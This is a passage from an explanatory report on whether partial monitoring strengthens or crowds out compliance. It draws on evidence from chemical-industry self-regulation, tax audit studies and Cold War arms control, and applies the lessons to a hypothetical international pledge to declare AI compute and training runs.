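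The programme specified practices rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by their chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

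King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, set out two predictions. A self-regulation programme could work without penalties if companies shamed their slower rivals, absorbed new values and shared good methods. Or companies could use membership as a "smoke screen", improving their reputation while doing little. Dirty companies would then have a reason to join, and members would have less reason to make an effort.

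King and Lenox tested these predictions using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. If plants of a given size and branch usually emitted 100 units, one that emitted 130 counted as relatively dirty, even if a larger plant emitted 1,000.

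Companies were more likely to belong to the programme if they had higher emissions than similar competitors, were larger, specialised in chemicals or had well-known names. This suggests that companies joined partly because they had a reputation to protect or a poor record to offset, so membership was not evidence of better behaviour.

Members also did not improve faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's models, members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time. That method had limited data on changes in membership, because few companies joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no measurable improvement than that it made pollution worse.

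Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The programme may also have helped in ways that emissions data do not show, such as better emergency planning. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after the programme started, perhaps because the public paid more attention to them. That would be an unusual way for a promise to succeed, though, since the companies that had not made it changed the most.

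King and Lenox contrast this programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which earlier research had judged highly successful. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and regulation had reduced the competition between them. It also had the backing of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a company, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies therefore had reason to take criticism from their peers seriously.

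### What certification added

Responsible Care offers a rare test of partial monitoring because it added checks to an existing voluntary pledge. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the changes in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by peers, which covered companies' management systems but not their emissions. In 2002 it announced compulsory certification by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

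The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were below a certain level. In the reference case, this would be like checking that B has an office for declaring training runs but not whether the office declares them all.

The published version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 to see whether the gap between members and non-members changed once certification became compulsory. If, for example, members' emissions fell by 30% and non-members' by 28%, only the 2-point difference could be an effect of certification, since the other 28 points would probably have happened anyway. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect.

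The 2013 draft had estimated a small reduction that could have been due to chance. Members' plants had higher emissions than other plants throughout the period. Certification therefore did not fix the programme's earlier weakness, but it also did not visibly make companies less willing to cut pollution.

This is limited evidence against the idea that any weak check on an organisation will backfire. A check can crowd out voluntary effort only where there is some to displace, and Responsible Care may have had little left. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. King and Lenox had also found no extra improvement among members in the years without outside checks. A compute pledge that some governments were keeping out of conviction would have more voluntary effort for a weak check to displace.

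Certification has looked more useful under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also uses outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies that found certified plants reduced emissions more than uncertified ones. Companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so a certificate can distinguish those willing to be audited. In Responsible Care, every member had to be certified to remain in the association, so a certificate no longer distinguished one member from another.

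### Surveillance and threats

Checks by a regulator with legal powers had a clearer effect. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, a company that found, reported and corrected its own violations could receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel examined which of the plants that committed to this self-policing kept their commitment.

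Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

Neither pure deterrence nor the theory that all control displaces good motives fully explains these findings. Deterrence can explain why close surveillance helped, but it predicts that an explicit threat would help too. The displacement theory can explain why threats did harm, but not why surveillance helped. Short and Toffel's results make sense if surveillance assured each plant that its competitors were also being watched, while a threat changed why the plant had made its promise. A manager who signs to escape a penalty has achieved that goal by signing, while one who signs without that pressure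 may have meant to change something.

The plants were not assigned to these conditions at random. Regulators may have threatened the plants they already distrusted, and those plants might have broken their promises anyway. But it is plausible that a plant's past record matters, and a related study also points to this. *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), a Government Executive article, describes earlier work in which Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average. The evidence for this was strong among plants with clean records, but there was none among plants with more problematic records.

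Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants that committed to self-policing. That was a reasonable reward for plants with clean records but a poor policy for the rest. If A relaxed its monitoring as soon as B signed a compute pledge, it would reward B without knowing whether B deserved it.

### Where crowding out appeared

In workplaces, the losses from monitoring appeared in punctuality and difficult tasks, which depend on a willingness that employers can't easily specify. Simple, measurable work held up or improved. Inspectors checking a compute pledge should therefore also record how quickly the other party answers questions and whether it still volunteers information the pledge doesn't require.

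Schmelz found less resistance to enforcement among people who trusted the government, but Mulder and colleagues found that laboratory sanctions did the most damage among people who had trusted one another. The results may differ because the first group trusted the enforcer and the second trusted their fellow members. People who trust an enforcer are less likely to see a check as hostile, but a sanction can erode trust among members by making everyone's motives look doubtful. In a pledge between A and B, each state is the other's enforcer and only fellow member. A neutral inspectorate would separate the two roles, and B could accept its visits without trusting A.

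Individuals showed the clearest signs of resentment, while organisations showed few. Chemical companies did not measurably reduce their efforts when auditors arrived, and self-policing plants kept their commitments better under close surveillance. Companies may take less offence at being monitored than students or parents do, or competition may have left them little voluntary restraint to lose. Explicit threats were the only form of control associated with worse follow-through by organisations, and these were made before the organisations committed. A government that obtains a compute pledge through trade sanctions would therefore probably need stronger monitoring than it would with a partner that joined willingly.

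The unmonitored promise failed under conditions that many compute pledges would share. Membership brought a better reputation, outsiders could not easily compare members' conduct, and the association never expelled anyone. King and Lenox could measure the failure only because US law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. If states declared compute only under a pledge, nobody would have similar figures for the states outside it, so others could not check members' claims that the pledge had changed their behaviour.

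## Evidence from tax audits

Tax authorities have even better records than the emissions reports that King and Lenox used, and no other kind of partial monitoring has produced as much data. They receive returns from most people who earn an income, whether or not they audit them, and can follow the same person for years. Some also audit people at random, so researchers can separate the effect of an audit from the suspicions that usually prompt one.

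Tax audits are also rare. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only about 1% of self-employed taxpayers each year. In the earlier example of a 30% tax, hiding income is profitable on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 50%, so an audit rate of 1% should deter almost nobody. Yet individuals in the United States reported most of the tax they owed between 2014 and 2016, failing to report 16.7%, according to an official estimate cited in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025).

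Some scholars attribute this gap to an inner willingness to pay, often called tax morale. If they are right, much compliance is voluntary, and clumsy audits could damage it. The gap may instead exist because most people have little chance to cheat.

### Income that someone else reports

An experiment in Denmark supports the second explanation. The tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used the results to separate two kinds of income. Third parties such as employers and banks report most income to the authority. The authority learns of the rest, such as a sole trader's earnings, only if the taxpayer reports it.

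In Denmark, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for income reported only by the taxpayer, according to *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes hid about 2% of their income overall. The total was low more because cheating was difficult than because people were morally reluctant to cheat, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

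Lederman makes a similar argument about the United States. As Oei (2016) summarises it in *Does Enforcement Reduce Compliance?*, third-party reporting works like an invisible audit. A wage earner who leaves out her salary will almost certainly be caught, even without an audit. The audit rate is therefore a poor guide to the probability of detection, and it is much less puzzling that people pay their taxes.

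Compliance doesn't disappear without monitoring, since Danes still reported 63% of the income that only they knew about. Some may have feared an audit more than the odds justified, some may have had customers whose records could expose them, and some were probably honest.

A compute pledge would involve both kinds of information. A chip maker's sales records and a cloud company's logs resemble third-party reports, while a government laboratory that owns its chips would report on itself, as a sole trader does. But a Danish employer has little reason to lie for its staff, whereas a cloud company in state B may have to report whatever B's government wants.

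The year after the audits, the Danish authority sent randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample a letter threatening an audit. Recipients reported more of the income that only they knew about, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit, as deterrence models predict.

### What people report after an audit

The Danes who had been through an audit also declared more self-reported income the next year. The post-audit effect is the change an audit causes in a person's later reporting. Standard theory predicts that this effect is very small. Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax Compliance After An Audit*, explain that people who already know the audit rate and the penalties learn nothing from an audit. A fine leaves them poorer and perhaps more cautious, but an audit that finds nothing should not affect their reporting. Real taxpayers have to guess the audit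 rate, so an audit can raise or lower their guess.

On average, random audits have raised later reporting. According to Beer and colleagues' summary of earlier work, self-employed people in Britain declared more for at least five years after an audit (Advani and colleagues), and Americans did so for three years before the increase faded (DeBacker and colleagues). Advani and colleagues think the British effect lasted because the tax authority had learned from the audit what each person was likely to earn.

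Audits have had worse results in other countries. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* cites research that found audits had no effect on the value-added tax paid by firms in Pakistan, and a study of Argentina and Chile in which audits lowered later compliance among those caught cheating.

An average can also conceal opposite reactions. Beer and colleagues followed 2,453 self-employed Americans whom the IRS had audited over their 2007 returns, and compared them with similar people among 6,922 whom it had not audited. They matched people on reported income, profitability and the IRS's own risk score. The audited group as a whole reported between 12% and 16% more income after one year, and the difference was no longer significant after three. The average combined two very different responses:

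| Result of the audit | Reported income after one year, compared with similar unaudited people | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors assessed extra tax | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| Auditors assessed no extra tax | 15% lower | 21% lower |

Part of this split could appear even if audits changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose two people each report an income of 100, but one earned 100 and the other earned 125 and hid a fifth of it. The next year each earns the same as before and is equally likely to report everything or hide a fifth. On average, the first will report 90 and the second 112.5. An audit of the first year's reports would have cleared the first person and billed the second, so the cleared taxpayer would seem to become less compliant and the caught one more compliant.

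Matching can't fully solve this problem, because nobody knows what the unaudited people really earned. Experienced examiners choose which risky returns to audit, and they may act on signs that the data don't record. Beer and colleagues did find that the audited and matched groups followed similar trends before the audit, which makes it less likely that year-to-year swings explain the whole difference.

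Norway's tax authority randomly audited about 10% of the taxpayers who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner (roughly $570 to $5,700) under "Other deductions". *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) compared 3,476 audited people with 26,775 others. About 36% of the audited people could not justify their claims. They had to pay the missing tax, but only 1.5% of them also paid a penalty.

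Even so, these people claimed less for five years, 12% less in the first year and 5% less in the fifth. By the sixth year the main estimate was no longer statistically significant. People who had justified their claims did not measurably change their behaviour.

Fear of punishment explains this poorly, since there was almost no punishment. Hebous and colleagues argue that many of those who failed the audit had made honest mistakes and learned the rules from it. Those who failed were less likely to be self-employed than those who passed, and they claimed smaller deductions in other years. The audits did not change reported gross income, but there was little room for change because Norwegian returns come pre-filled with third-party figures. Some taxpayers who passed may not have reacted because they had already sent in every document the authority needed and so never noticed the audit.

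Signatories to a new compute pledge would also make honest mistakes, for example about whether two linked training runs count as one. A check that settled such a question could make later declarations more accurate without any threat of punishment.

How an audit is carried out also matters. In 2025 Beer, Erard and colleagues reported results for about 380,000 self-employed Americans, of whom more than 3,000 had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 returns and almost 14,000 had a mail audit. Mail audits usually cover less and cost the IRS $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for face-to-face audits. By 2023 the IRS was conducting about 85% of its audits by mail. The table shows how much more or less tax audited people reported afterwards than similar people who weren't audited.

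| Type of audit | Began before the next year's return | Began after the next year's return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 42% more | 21% more |
| By mail | 3% less in the first year, 6% less in the second | 26% more |

Only the early mail audits lowered later reporting, and only slightly, by $71 and $127 per person. Audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 had similar effects. The researchers could not explain why timing mattered. If the impersonal letter or the narrow focus had caused the losses, late mail audits should have lowered reporting too.

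In one survey, most people whom the IRS had audited by mail said they had not been audited. A cheap remote check can therefore fail to deter because the other side doesn't recognise it as a check.

### When audits seem to backfire

Three other lines of research suggest that more checking can produce less compliance. The oldest is a 1990s experiment in Minnesota, in which the state sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers saying it would closely examine their next returns. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001), Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian found that low- and middle-income people reported more after the warning, as Becker's model predicts, but high-income people reported less than similar people who got no letter.

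The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects to bargain over the final figure has a reason to start low, especially if the auditor is unlikely to find everything. On this account, people with good advisers took the letter as a warning to prepare for an argument, and it did not offend anyone's sense of duty. A state that expects inspectors to dispute its figures could likewise leave doubtful training runs out of its first declaration.

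The second line of research compares countries. Mendoza, Wielhouwer and Kirchler (*The backfiring effect of auditing on tax compliance*, 2017) used data on 50 countries from 2003 to 2014. They measured auditing by the number of checks per 100 taxpayers, which averaged 7.4, and evasion by asking business executives how common it was. Evasion fell as auditing rose from a low level, but rose again beyond a certain point.

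This U-shape is the reverse of the pattern critics of weak monitoring fear, in which the first few checks do the most harm. Mendoza and colleagues expected light auditing to encourage voluntary compliance by showing honest people that the authority is trying to catch cheats. They expected heavy auditing to look like distrust or harassment, or to suggest that everyone else was cheating.

The location of the turning point is uncertain. In Mendoza and colleagues' main model, evasion is lowest at just over half the typical level of auditing, but in other versions of the model the turning point falls anywhere from about a third of the typical level to a fifth above it. The executives' opinions are also an imperfect measure, because a country that audits a lot may uncover more scandals and so seem more dishonest. The count of checks treats a form letter and a long inspection as equal. Mendoza and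 colleagues found no sign that earlier evasion led to more auditing, but they accept that their data can't rule out other links between the two.

The third concern is that an audit takes time and money even from people who did nothing wrong. *The Effect of Audit Burden on Subsequent Tax Evasion* (Hageman, LaMothe and Marshall, 2021) reports experiments that varied this burden for US taxpayers recruited online. Burdensome audits increased compliance among people who had cheated but reduced it among people who had been honest. Follow-up experiments suggested that an apology might reduce this harm, whereas a payment did not.

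Audits burden honest people as well as cheats, while penalties fall only on cheats, so an honest person who is audited may start to feel that honesty brings no advantage. A data centre operator could come to feel the same if inspectors closed the site for a week and found nothing. In these experiments, paying people for the lost time was the only remedy that did not work, though it seems the obvious one.

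### Why cleared taxpayers might report less

Beer and colleagues found that people in the United States reported less income after an audit that cleared them. If this finding holds, these people may have lost goodwill, or they may have learned that audits are less dangerous than they had feared. An inspectorate should check less often or more politely if the problem is lost goodwill, but more thoroughly if people have learned that audits miss things.

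Lederman favours the second explanation, which fits the deterrence model because a cleared taxpayer may expect fewer audits and milder penalties. Audits also generally raise later tax payments considerably, which is hard to reconcile with widespread resentment. Oei's account of a workshop on Lederman's draft adds other explanations that do not involve a change in motives. Some people may have learned from the audit that they had been paying too much, while others may have learned how to evade tax by seeing how auditors work.

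The timing of the US audits fits this explanation poorly. Most of the audits that Beer and colleagues studied were still open when the next year's returns were due, so many of the taxpayers whom auditors later cleared did not yet know the result and could not have concluded that the auditor had missed something. Resentment at being audited fits the timing better, and so does a mistaken belief that an audit this year makes one next year unlikely.

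Researchers call that mistake the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb won't land in the same crater. They can test for it in laboratory experiments, where they know everyone's true income. Kasper and Rablen gave 273 participants an income in each round and asked how much of it they wished to declare. The tax was 25%, and the fine was twice the tax evaded. The groups differed in how the experimenter chose people for audit.

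| How people were chosen | Change in the declared share of income after an audit |
|---|---|
| At random, with a known 10% chance | Down 13.2 percentage points |
| At random, with an unknown chance between 5% and 15% | Down 2.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| The 10% who declared the least | Up 19.2 points |

In the first group, people's estimates of their chance of being audited fell by 4.3 points after an audit, even though the researchers reminded them of the true chance in every round and paid them for accurate estimates. This is good evidence that an audit can lower perceived risk without revealing any weakness in the auditor.

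The sizes of these effects are less reliable. Someone who has just declared everything can't declare more after an audit, which pulls the average down. When Kasper and Rablen removed such cases, the change in the first group became a rise of 7.3 points. That correction may go too far, because it also removes many people who would have declared less anyway. In Kasper and Alm's experiment, people who had declared a large share of their income cut that share by about 16 points in the next round even when nobody audited them, and people who had declared little raised it by about 17 points. Much of the 19.2-point rise among the lowest declarers could therefore have happened without an audit.

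Kasper and Alm's experiment comes closest to a test of Lederman's argument. Their 333 participants faced audits that found between 30% and 100% of any hidden income. They estimate that an audit that found nothing would lower the share of income declared in the next round by about 5 percentage points. Each percentage point of hidden income that an audit found offset this drop by about 0.09 points, so an audit that found everything raised the declared share by about 4 points overall. By these estimates, an audit must find slightly more than half of what a person hides to avoid lowering the share they declare next. Early research that Kasper and Alm cite put the average detection rate of senior US tax examiners at around 50%.

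They also looked for a loss of goodwill and did not find one. Of the people who declared everything in the first round, the 26 who were audited cut their next declaration by 21%, and the other 49 cut theirs by 24%. But these groups are small. The tax also paid for nothing of value to the participants, so they may have had little goodwill to lose.

The experiment supports Lederman's view that poor audits encourage cheating, but suggests a somewhat different reason. Participants knew before each decision how likely an audit was and how much it would find, so a failed audit gave them no new information. They apparently judged the risk by how their last audit had felt. The effect lasted only one round, whereas the drop in the US data lasted at least three years.

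It is also unclear how often cleared taxpayers report less. The pattern first appeared in British data, but Kasper and Rablen note that Advani and colleagues used a longer version of the same data and a different method and found no change among cleared taxpayers. A study of Italy and one of Norway by Hebous and colleagues also found no change. Most cleared taxpayers probably report about as much as before. Where they do report less, the experiments suggest the cause is a lower perceived risk, but the timing in the US data and the experiments on burden leave resentment as a possible cause.

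### A tax that nobody enforced

Most audit studies, like the call-centre experiment, begin with people who already face some checks, so they can't show how the first checks affect goodwill. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, avoided this problem by studying a local church tax in Germany. Members were legally required to pay it, but the church had historically done nothing to deter evasion, so any payment at the outset was voluntary. The tax therefore closely resembles a compute pledge without monitoring.

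The 2014 working paper used records of what people paid and what they owed. The church also encouraged people to donate by paying more than they owed, so the data included both evaders and donors under the same rules. A field experiment then added deterrence for some people and rewards for others.

Because some people already paid in full, the design allows an unusually clean test of crowding out. A member who owes 50 euros and pays 60 has nothing to fear from an audit, so the threat of one gives her no new reason to pay. If her payment falls after the threat, the only plausible cause is that the threat has weakened her wish to give. For a member who owes 50 and pays 10, the threat could raise payment through fear and lower it by weakening goodwill, and the data would show only the net effect.

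Dwenger and colleagues found that voluntary payment was substantial, and some of it seems to have come from a sense of duty. They found no crowding out when they added deterrence. The 2014 version of their paper could explain all the results by adding "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving itself, to Allingham and Sandmo's model. In the combined model, a member who pays 10 euros out of conscience still has that reason to pay when audits begin, and fear of detection adds to it. Theories of crowding out reject this assumption, called separability, but it held in this case.

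The result is fairly strong evidence because it comes from real payments in a setting that started with no enforcement at all. It differs from the result of the Colombian experiment, perhaps because the villagers could see the rule failing, while church members can't see what their neighbours pay.

A German who objects to the church tax can leave the church, so those who remain are probably more attached to it than a government is to a compute pledge with its rival. That attachment may make them more tolerant of being checked. A compute pledge would be most like the church tax in its first year or two, before the parties had learned how much the inspectors missed.

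### The quality of a check and what it finds

Deterrence models treat frequency and accuracy as interchangeable, because only their product enters the detection probability. The table uses Kasper and Alm's estimates to show how much this leaves out. Each row is a combination of frequency and accuracy that gives A a detection probability of 20%, the threshold in the reference case. The third column applies their estimate of how people respond to an audit, and the last column averages this response over everyone, including people who were not audited.

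| Share of parties checked | Share of violations a check finds | Change in compliance after a check | Average change across all parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | Up 4.2 points | Up 0.8 points |
| 40% | 50% | Down 0.3 points | Down 0.1 points |
| 67% | 30% | Down 2.1 points | Down 1.4 points |

Few and thorough checks do better than many superficial ones, but the gap between the first row and the last is only about 2 points. In the same experiment, raising the detection probability by one percentage point raised compliance by about 0.9 points, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 2.5 points of detection probability. If A could run many more checks by making them shallower, the higher detection probability might easily outweigh the worse after-effects. The differences in the field are much larger, with a 42% rise after early face-to-face audits and small falls after early audits by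 mail. This may be because real taxpayers don't know the odds and learn about them from each audit.

How an authority selects people for audits may also matter. Kasper and Rablen suggest that people take the risk of an audit more seriously when their own declaration affects it. Inspectors under a pledge could apply this by visiting the sites where declared compute falls furthest short of what satellite images or electricity use suggest. However, B might read a targeted inspection as an accusation. The two sides could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a formula that selects sites from this evidence, so that neither government would have to choose to make the visit.

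Inspectors must also decide what to disclose when they find no violations. Taxpayers seem to learn from an audit whether or not it catches them, and a state with a team of analysts would learn faster. A detailed report would reassure other governments, but it would also show the inspected state which buildings and records the inspectors had not examined.

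## Evidence from arms control and other treaties

Unlike taxpayers, who can't opt out of audits, governments can refuse to sign a treaty that would admit inspectors. Requiring inspections can therefore do harm by preventing an agreement. The evidence is also harder to interpret than tax data, because few arms control treaties exist, nobody assigns inspections to states at random, and governments often keep their real motives secret for decades.

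### Whether treaties change what states do

States appear to keep most of their treaty promises, and scholars disagree about why. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) argues that governments generally mean to comply. A government signs only what broadly suits it, usually after long bargaining among its own ministries. Officials follow the rules because they feel bound by law, and because recalculating the costs and benefits each time would use up scarce staff time. Chayes and Chayes accept that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, so they adopt it as a working assumption.

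Chayes and Chayes argue that many violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or the time that change takes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years later, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, assistance and transparency, and would reserve sanctions for flagrant cases. Checks then serve largely to show what has gone wrong, much like the Norwegian audits that taught people the rules for deductions.

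Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that states may be choosing treaties that require little. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts, finds few despite a 75% cut in rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done without it.

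Suppose each member of a treaty promises to cut its arsenal from 100 missiles to 98, but would have cut it to 97 without the treaty. Every member complies, but the treaty has changed nothing. Now suppose each member of a second treaty promises to cut from 100 to 60, and would also have cut to 97 without it. If half of them reach 60 and the other half stop at 80, only 50% comply, but the average arsenal is 70, which is 27 missiles lower than it would have been.

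Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues model two states that each start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation against a violator are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Several well-known arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly their existing number. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The missile treaties at the end of the Cold War went deeper, but the Soviet political system was changing so fast that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without them.

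The duty to declare training runs in the reference case could be shallow for a state that already announces its largest runs, since it would give up almost nothing by complying, but deep for a state that hides them.

Governments choose a treaty's checks as well as its promises, so every comparison between treaties with different checks is subject to selection bias. Inspected treaties will look worse than uninspected ones if governments insist on inspectors where the temptation to cheat is strongest, and better if they accept inspectors only where they have nothing to hide. Comparing how the same states handle the same problem as the checks change is more informative.

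Chayes and Chayes describe one such case, involving oil tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. Nobody could easily measure this at sea, and stricter limits achieved little. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which port officials can inspect. Compliance came close to 100% even though the new rule cost more than the old one, so an easier promise can't explain the improvement. Politics had also shifted, since the big oil companies no longer sided with the shipping industry. The closer checks did not visibly make shipowners less cooperative.

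### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but an underground test can look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By February 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

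The original request implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. On that estimate, three random visits would cover 3% of them and seven would cover 7%, both far below the 20% deterrence threshold in the reference case. But a weapons programme needs a series of tests. If the Soviet Union had carried out ten secret tests, inspectors would have had about a 26% chance of visiting at least one of the sites with three inspections a year, and about 52% with seven. They would also have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the odds would have been higher.

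Soviet leaders objected to inspections mainly because of spying. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev often called three inspections sufficient and regarded more than that as espionage. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on their way to a site. Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he had agreed to two or three visits only for the sake of a treaty. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

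Matters got worse through a misunderstanding in which Soviet officials believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore thought he had met the American demand, and the American refusal must have looked to him like a retreat. In April 1963 the two Western governments reportedly suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three.

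The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. That treaty needed no inspectors. Burr and Montford note that it also made underground testing routine. The dispute over a handful of inspection visits may therefore have reduced security by far more than the visits could have added. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had argued that having no treaty was riskier than having an imperfect one. Even with a deal on the number of visits, a full test ban might still have failed, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing.

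### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for failures like this one. A treaty needs enough monitoring to convince each side that it would catch the other cheating. But that much monitoring may also reveal where a state is weak, and its rival could use this knowledge in an arms race or a war. If the monitoring that reassures one state would endanger the other, they can't make a deal.

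Their model makes the first requirement precise. State B has promised not to build a new weapon. Let s be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and t the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The weapon would be worth W to B and the effort costs k. B also receives a reward R for complying, which it loses once A finds out. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, B complies when

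(s + t(1 − s)) × R ≥ sW − k

With invented values of s = 0.1, R = 20, W = 100 and k = 2, B complies if monitoring exposes at least 33% of unfinished efforts. If B could build the weapon twice as fast (s = 0.2), monitoring would have to expose about 88%.

The second requirement sets a ceiling on monitoring. Suppose inspections thorough enough to expose more than 50% of efforts would also show A how to disable B's other forces. Any level of monitoring between 33% and 50% then works in the slower case, but no level works in the faster case. The ceiling is lower where B keeps other secrets in the same buildings, as it might in a military laboratory.

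Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off, a deal is always possible and never needs perfect monitoring. In their account, partial monitoring can therefore be the best that two rivals can agree on, and it can be enough.

The evidence from the years between the world wars is persuasive because much of it comes from confidential papers. British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces because visitors would have seen how few supplies Britain had, and since they were writing for one another, they had little reason to invent a pretext. Large warships, by contrast, took years to build, mostly in the open, and the great powers limited them in the 1920s without inspections, relying on spies and the press.

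Downs and colleagues judge those naval treaties more harshly. They cite historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, that one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced, and that the United States missed most of the violations. Coe and Vaynman consider small excesses in tonnage unimportant. Foreign observers could apparently count battleships well enough but could not weigh them. When American officials did learn of violations, domestic politics discouraged them from responding. A pledge without penalties would also leave detected violations without consequences.

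### Missile factories

The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, included intrusive inspections. Satellites couldn't reliably track these missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. Chayes and Chayes note that when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspection in 1987, the United States backed away from the idea.

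The negotiators agreed to give inspectors less access and better instruments. Inspectors could monitor one production site in each country, and a sensor at the Soviet site showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to conceal waste and incompetence, not to protect military strength. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the treaty as a case in which new verification methods widened the range of possible agreements.

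Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s, after the inspections had ended. This sequence fits the theory that inspections deter violations better than the theory that they crowd out voluntary compliance. Thirteen years of inspections also seem to have left little lasting trust, though relations had deteriorated for many other reasons.

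Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power may explain more of the original agreement than the sensor does. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader taking office, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise may therefore have led to both the inspections and the goodwill, so this case does not show how much trust the inspections created.

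### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no standing verification system. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, so it did not need inspectors to make it comply. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

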